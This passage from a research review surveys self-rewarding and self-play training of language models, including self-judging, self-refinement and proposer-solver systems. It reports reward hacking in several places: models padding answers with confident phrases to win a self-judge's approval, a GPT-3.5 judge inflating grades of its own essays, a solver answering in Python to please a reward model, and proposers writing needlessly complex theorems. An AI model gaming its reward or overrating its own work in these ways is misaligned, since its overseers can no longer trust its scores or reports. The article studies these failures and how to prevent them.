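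Ding also trained a small transformer to decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. Runs collapsed more often when there were more problems and when the starting model was less confident. Ding then built a version that cannot have a shared preference. It processes the digits both as given and with the halves swapped, then subtracts one output from the other, which cancels anything that pushes all answers the same way. This version never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back, some runs collapsed again, and with a strong enough bias almost all of them did.

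These experiments are good evidence that shared parameters can cause the collapse, but the theory predicts it poorly in real networks. One transformer started with almost every problem in the safe range and still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Predictions based on the networks before training were right 71% of the time, which is no better than predicting a collapse every time. Ding did not test pretrained language models.

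A bonus for keeping the two answers equally common did not stop the transformer's accuracy from falling to chance either. The bonus prevented it from giving one answer to everything, but the transformer learned another rule unrelated to the task.

### Asking the model whether it is right

A model can also produce its own reward by judging each answer, rather than by counting votes. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) prompts a model with "Is the answer correct?" and uses the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. With Qwen3-4B-Base judging its own answers, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as that of a model trained on the correct answers.

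When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions were full of phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and some repeated the final answer many times. The model had learned to make confident statements because the judge tended to accept them.

Ordinary reward hacking seems a better explanation than leniency, which was probably not the main cause. In the shorter runs, a judge that changed along with the model gave about the same results as a frozen copy of the original. If the judge were equally generous to every answer, the extra reward would also cancel out when the update subtracts the group's average.

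Adding three other models as judges and averaging the four verdicts made the reward smoother. Accuracy still collapsed, because the model found phrases that most of the judges accepted.

Giving the judge some correct answers worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, and declined slightly when it had the answer for only 1%. The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few answers were enough. If the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.99 to 0.001, the reward falls from −0.01 to −6.9, so a false solution that the judge can recognize brings a large penalty.

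Self-judging also works better when checking an answer is easier than finding it. He et al. trained models on Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model checked its own solutions, which takes only simple arithmetic. Its checking accuracy dipped around step 200 and then recovered, while its true success rate kept rising. A model that could already follow instructions started above 60%, ended above 80%, and worked with either of two checking prompts, while the base model worked with only one. Rentschler and Roberts saw collapse only after extended training, so a longer Countdown run might still fail.

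A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, finds that models that reason better also tend to judge better, especially in mathematics and coding. A model that judges its own answers is therefore likely to judge poorly on the problems it finds hardest, where it most needs correction.

### Rising grades without training

A model's grades can drift away from quality even if its weights never change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model act as both author and judge of college application essays, starting with 23 written by people. The judge graded an essay from 1 to 10 and gave advice, the author rewrote it, and the cycle repeated five times. Three human readers then graded each version, using the same written criteria as the judge and without seeing the earlier versions.

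With GPT-3.5, the judge and the readers gave the original essays similar grades. The judge's grades then rose well above the readers' and stayed high, while the readers' grades fell in the last round. Both sets of grades kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also graded its essays more generously than the readers did, but the readers gave its later versions higher grades than its earlier ones.

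The criteria were fixed, so the model could not have made them easier, but the judge changed how it applied them. Pan and colleagues gave the same GPT-3.5 essays to a second copy of the judge that had not seen the conversation, and its grades stayed close to the readers'. The gap between the original judge's grades and the readers' was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier drafts, and it grew when they shared three drafts instead of one. When they saw different numbers of drafts, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Grading the final draft in a fresh conversation is therefore an easy way to check whether an essay has really improved.

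Both models are now old, and GPT-4's better result suggests that stronger models may be less prone to this. The earlier figures on rewards that rose without a held-out gain come from more recent work in *SpecBench* (2026) on agents that repeatedly revise code. But those agents were improving an easy-to-compute performance measure, so the result doesn't show whether newer models still overrate their own writing.

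## Models that invent the tasks they train on

In the experiments on majority voting, the model graded its own answers to math problems that people had written. Since 2025, several systems have let the model write the problems too, which removes most or all of the need for outside data.

In these systems, a *proposer* writes a task and a *solver* attempts it several times. The solver earns reward for answers that are correct or that match the result of a vote. The proposer's reward depends on how the solver did. Both then learn, and the proposer writes new tasks for the updated solver. Earlier work in games and robotics trained pairs of agents, such as Alice and Bob, in this way, but a language model can write a far wider range of tasks, including nonsensical ones.

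Here the proposer selects the objective. If it were rewarded with the solver's score, it would do best by writing trivial tasks. Three systems from 2025 instead reward it for tasks on which the solver fails or gives inconsistent answers. This removes the incentive to write easy tasks, but a task can also be hard because it is ambiguous, impossible or needlessly complicated.

### Three ways to pay a proposer

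*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to be both proposer and solver of tasks built from short Python programs. The proposer writes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. The solver then has to work out the missing output, an input that would produce a given output, or the program itself. Since the interpreter supplies the answers, the proposer does not need to know them. Training began from a single program that returns its input unchanged.

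*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of a model and ordinary math questions. One copy, the solver, answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct, with no program checking it.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to open-ended requests. One model writes both the requests and the replies, and a separate, fixed reward model scores the replies.

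The proposers' rewards are:

Absolute Zero: 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise

R-Zero: 1 − 2|m − ½| − repetition penalty, but never below 0

Language Self-Play: −V

Here s is the solver's success rate, m is the share of its answers that match the most common one, and V is the average score of its replies. R-Zero's penalty is the share of the current batch made up of near-copies of the question.

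The table compares the three rewards on five tasks, with ten attempts at each. It leaves out the repetition penalty and assumes that a reply scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.

| Task | Correct answers | Most common answer | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Language Self-Play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Middling | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Very hard | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
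| Badly worded, with two equally common wrong answers | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Impossible, with ten different answers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Language Self-Play rewards tasks only for being difficult, so tasks that nobody can do get the highest reward. Absolute Zero also rewards difficulty, but gives nothing for a task that the solver never gets right. Its formula therefore gives the highest reward to a task that the solver gets right in only one of its attempts, although Zhao and colleagues describe the reward as favoring moderate difficulty.

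R-Zero rewards uncertainty, so a moderately difficult question and a badly worded one earn the same reward if each splits the solver's answers in half. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) similarly criticizes using this reward to teach a model to use tools, because it measures only how uncertain the solver is, not whether a problem needs a tool.

Rewarding intermediate success rates depends on having reliable answers. SPICE, another system from 2025, gets them by basing its questions on documents. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SPICE's proposer as receiving the highest reward when the variance of the responses is 0.25, which corresponds to a success rate of one half.

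### Early gains and later decline

Absolute Zero raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on coding and math tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The new score was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems people had selected. Most of the gain was in math, although the model trained only on code.

Training the proposer contributed little. In an ablation on the general version of the same model, the full system raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8, and a version with an untrained proposer raised it to 45.4. The full system also shows the proposer some of its past tasks and asks for different ones. Without those examples, the average was 43.8, a drop about twice as large as the one from leaving the proposer untrained.

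R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on math tests from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, but the average fell to 46.5 in the fourth. Smaller models peaked earlier. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The solver from the first round got 59% of the first set right and 47% of the third, so the questions had become harder. Over the same three rounds, the accuracy of the majority vote, which the solver was trained to match, fell from 79% to 63%.

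This is the reverse of easy-objective drift, since the tasks became harder while the scorer became less reliable. R-Zero limits the problem with a filter that keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the vote. Without the filter, the average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7. The filter removes questions that get many different answers, but it would keep the badly worded question in the table.

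In Language Self-Play, the requests the model generated became harder during training. After 500 steps, it generated a question about how project work differs between Montessori and traditional classrooms. After 1,000, it generated a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 meters with only a 12-liter scuba tank, and after 1,500, a request for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters.

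Some runs eventually degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not that was helpful. This is ordinary reward hacking by the solver, and the proposer's reward did not prevent it. Kuba and colleagues fixed the problem by having a frozen copy of the original model give both roles a second score, which rewards clear requests and useful replies. They could then continue training "effectively, indefinitely".

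The measured benefit of the second score was small. Trained with the second score, the model won 40.6% of comparisons with the original model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Trained without it, the model won 40.1%. The original would win a third of comparisons with itself, because ties are possible. A model trained in the ordinary way, on requests from an existing dataset, won 40.9%. When self-play started from that model, the win rate rose to 43.1% with the second score and fell to 40.0% without it.

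### A gate on the training data

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the stability of such loops depends more on the rewards or on which tasks enter the training data. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to write Python programs and predict their output. Their *data gate* admits a task only if the program runs without error and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, any response in a readable format enters the training data.

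Each role has two possible rewards. The solver earns reward either for matching the program's real output or for self-agreement, the share of its 16 answers that match the one being scored. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the program's real output or the output the proposer claimed it would have. Unlike the proposer's reward in Absolute Zero, this reward is highest for tasks the solver never gets right.

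Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a control language of 15 operators that the model had not seen. In this language, an expression and its inputs determine a single output, which is always a whole number. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 0.14 on the Python test and 0.53 on the control test.

| Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, control language |
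| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real output | Real output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Real output | Self-agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Self-agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | Real output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Real output | Self-agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Self-agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

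In Python, the gate mattered far more than the rewards. All three runs with the gate learned the task, and all four without it lost nearly all of the model's initial ability.

Pu and colleagues attribute the collapse to two causes. One is that a solver rewarded for self-agreement can earn the full reward by giving the same answer every time, as in the earlier experiments with majority votes. They track this by measuring the gap between the self-agreement reward and true accuracy. Without the gate, the gap approached 1.0 within about 200 steps, so the solver almost always agreed with itself and was almost never right.

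Without the gate, a solver rewarded for matching the real output also fails because the proposer writes programs whose output varies between runs. For example, Python can print the members of a set in a different order each time. A correct prediction may then be marked wrong, and the reward becomes mostly noise.

The control language separates the two causes because its outputs never vary. In it, solvers rewarded for matching real outputs stayed near their starting accuracy without a gate, while those rewarded for self-agreement got worse. The test has 150 problems, so the standard error is about four percentage points. Scores of 0.50 and 0.58 are therefore compatible with no change from 0.53, but 0.38 and 0.18 are not.

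Pu and colleagues conclude that solvers rewarded for real outputs do not need an explicit gate in this language. They may not need it for stability, but it could still help them learn. With real outputs for both roles, accuracy was 0.61 with the gate and 0.50 without it, a difference of about two standard errors.

### How far a gate can be trusted

*Survive or Collapse* makes the broader claim that a strict gate is enough for stability under every reward tested. The experiments on majority voting suggest that this would not hold everywhere. Such a gate is meant to ensure that problems have definite answers, but Shafayat and colleagues trained on math problems that had them, and accuracy still collapsed. Predicting program output may be safer because the model's most common answer is right more often. The runs in *Survive or Collapse* may also have been too short to show a collapse, since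 they lasted at most 700 steps and the most stable setting He and colleagues tried trained for about 1,000 steps before collapsing.

Even the strict gate lets some bad tasks through. A program that prints "heads" or "tails" at random gives the same output on two runs half the time. With five runs, it would pass only one time in 16.

Without the gate, and with self-agreement as the solver's reward, the Python run collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer's reward used real outputs instead of claimed ones. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the proposer writing clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's answers converge sooner, whether or not they are right. The evidence is only about speed, because both Python runs ended near zero. In the control language, the run that used real outputs ended higher than the one that used claimed outputs,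 at 0.38 compared with 0.18, so the paradox may not be general.

Pu and colleagues also opened the gate gradually by admitting a fraction ε of the tasks that should have failed. They used self-agreement for the solver and claimed outputs for the proposer.

| Share of bad tasks admitted, ε | Accuracy on Python output prediction |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.674 |
| 0.05 | 0.668 |
| 0.20 | 0.651 |
| 0.40 | 0.004 |

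The gap between self-agreement and accuracy on the training tasks was an early warning sign. It rose from 0.16 to 0.44 as ε increased from 0 to 0.05, although test accuracy barely changed. A broader average over several kinds of test was a much later one. At ε = 0.40, this average was still 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, while accuracy on the trained task had already fallen almost to zero.

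In another run, the gate stayed strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of bad tasks. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run that kept the gate strict. Pu and colleagues take this as evidence that relaxing the gate is harmful even after training has stabilized. But the run that admitted 5% from the beginning reached 0.668, so some of the difference may be random variation between runs.

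Even with a strict gate, the model eventually stopped improving. It learned mainly from new problems for about 160 steps, then from practice on stored ones for another 280. By the time progress stopped, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks qualified for training. Admitting more bad tasks did not help, and Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside instead.

### Theorems that are valid but useless

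*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when self-play runs for much longer. The goal is to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Training directly on the theorems stalls because the model learns nothing from a theorem it never proves. So for each unproved theorem, the proposer writes a simpler, related one for the solver to practice on.

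The new theorem earns the proposer nothing if the solver never proves it, or if its success rate is among the highest 30% in the batch. Otherwise the reward is 1 − s, as in Absolute Zero. Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS) multiplies this by the score of a third role, the *guide*:

proposer's reward = (1 − s) × guide's score

guide's score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance to the unproved theorem is scored from 0 to 5, and complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is zero.

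Suppose the solver proves one theorem in two of eight attempts. The theorem has a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundant assumptions. The guide gives it a score of 6, so the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. A second theorem has the same relevance, but its conclusion combines unrelated alternatives and has a complexity of 3, and the solver proves it in only one of eight attempts. The second theorem earns nothing with the guide, although without the guide it would earn 0.875, more than the first theorem's 0.75.

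All three roles start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and the guide's weights stay fixed during self-play. The guide's judgment is only partly its own, because Bailey and colleagues wrote its grading rules after watching a long trial run and noting what was wrong with the theorems. They also trained it to use the right format on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini.

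They compared SGS with the best of three methods that train only on the original theorems. They fitted a curve to each run and estimate that SGS would eventually prove 7% more theorems than this baseline. After 6.3 million attempted proofs, the small model had proved more theorems than a version with 671 billion parameters proved with four attempts per theorem. SGS also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that the baseline never solved, but SGS had made twice as many attempts.

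### What the guide prevented

Without the guide, the proposer drifted toward artificially complex theorems. The share of theorems with conclusions of the form "A or B or C" rose from below 10% to over 80%, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Such theorems suit a reward for low but nonzero success by the solver, because the solver needs to prove only one of the alternatives but first has to find the right one.

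These theorems gave the solver more to train on, but it proved fewer of the original ones. The estimated limit was 65.5% without the guide and 67.1% with it. The 1.6-point difference is not much larger than the uncertainty of about 1.1 points in the fitted curves, but the version with the guide was also ahead throughout training.

This drift therefore did limited damage. Freezing the proposer stopped the drift, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem on offer and ran out of useful practice. This version did better than the baseline but worse than the one with a trained proposer and no guide.

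Showing the proposer the unproved theorems mattered more. When Bailey and colleagues removed both the guide and these targets, self-play did no better than the baseline. The proposer still wrote many hard theorems, but practicing on them did not help prove the original ones.

The solver's training method can also leave the proposer with nothing to learn from. With CISPO, a method that compares attempts within a group, the solver's answers soon lost their variety. The solver then proved most theorems either every time or never, and the proposer received no reward for either. SGS with CISPO ended up no better than CISPO alone.

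### Two different failures

*Survive or Collapse* concludes that filtering the data matters more than improving the rewards, while *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* improves results by changing a reward. These findings are compatible because the two papers mostly study different failures.

Lean already serves the same purpose as Pu and colleagues' gate. The solver learns only from proofs that Lean accepts, so a false or meaningless theorem adds nothing to its training. SGS also rewards both roles according to real results, so it matches the most stable configuration in the Python experiment. As expected, even the version without a guide kept proving more theorems than the baseline.

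The guide deals with tasks that would pass any validity check. A theorem with ten unrelated alternatives can have a correct proof and still teach the solver nothing it needs. Pu and colleagues would probably not have seen this failure, because they measured accuracy on problems like the training tasks rather than progress on a fixed set of hard ones. The shortage of useful new tasks late in their runs may be related.

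They call the gate and the guide "orthogonal" and suggest combining them. The distinction between data and rewards is less clear than this implies, since rewarding the proposer also changes which tasks enter the data. In SGS, however, the solver can still train on a theorem even if the guide gives it zero. An obvious experiment is to use the guide as a gate and discard those theorems, but neither paper includes it.

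### Tasks that grow longer and more alike

A proposer can also write valid tasks of the right difficulty that become more and more alike. R-Zero uses a repetition penalty to prevent this, and removing it lowered the average score on math tests by 3.3 points. But the penalty only compares questions within the same batch, and it measures similarity by overlapping words.

Yu and colleagues measured the variety of R-Zero's questions using pairs of adjacent words. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, then recovered only because the questions had become much longer, and longer questions contain more distinct word pairs. The term "diversity illusion", from the title of *R-Diverse* (2026), fits this recovery. The questions also became harder to answer, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to their length.

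R-Few keeps R-Zero's reward for the proposer but adds a small set of human-labeled examples. The proposer receives zero to five of these examples each time it writes a question, and the solver trains on them alongside the invented questions. With this change, the length and variety of the questions stayed steady while their difficulty still rose.

The examples come from WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions from the web. The table gives averages over nine tests of math and general reasoning.

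| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, with all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The larger model did slightly better with about 11,600 labeled examples plus self-play than with the full collection, but the smaller model gained more from the full collection.

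These results don't show how much of the improvement came from better questions, because the solver also learned directly from the labeled examples and the comparison lacks a model trained on the same 5% alone. Huang and colleagues included such a control in a separate experiment. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on labeled math problems alone gave an average of 49.0 on math tests, about the same as R-Zero alone. Running R-Zero first and then training on the labeled problems gave 51.3, so self-play added something the labeled data did not.
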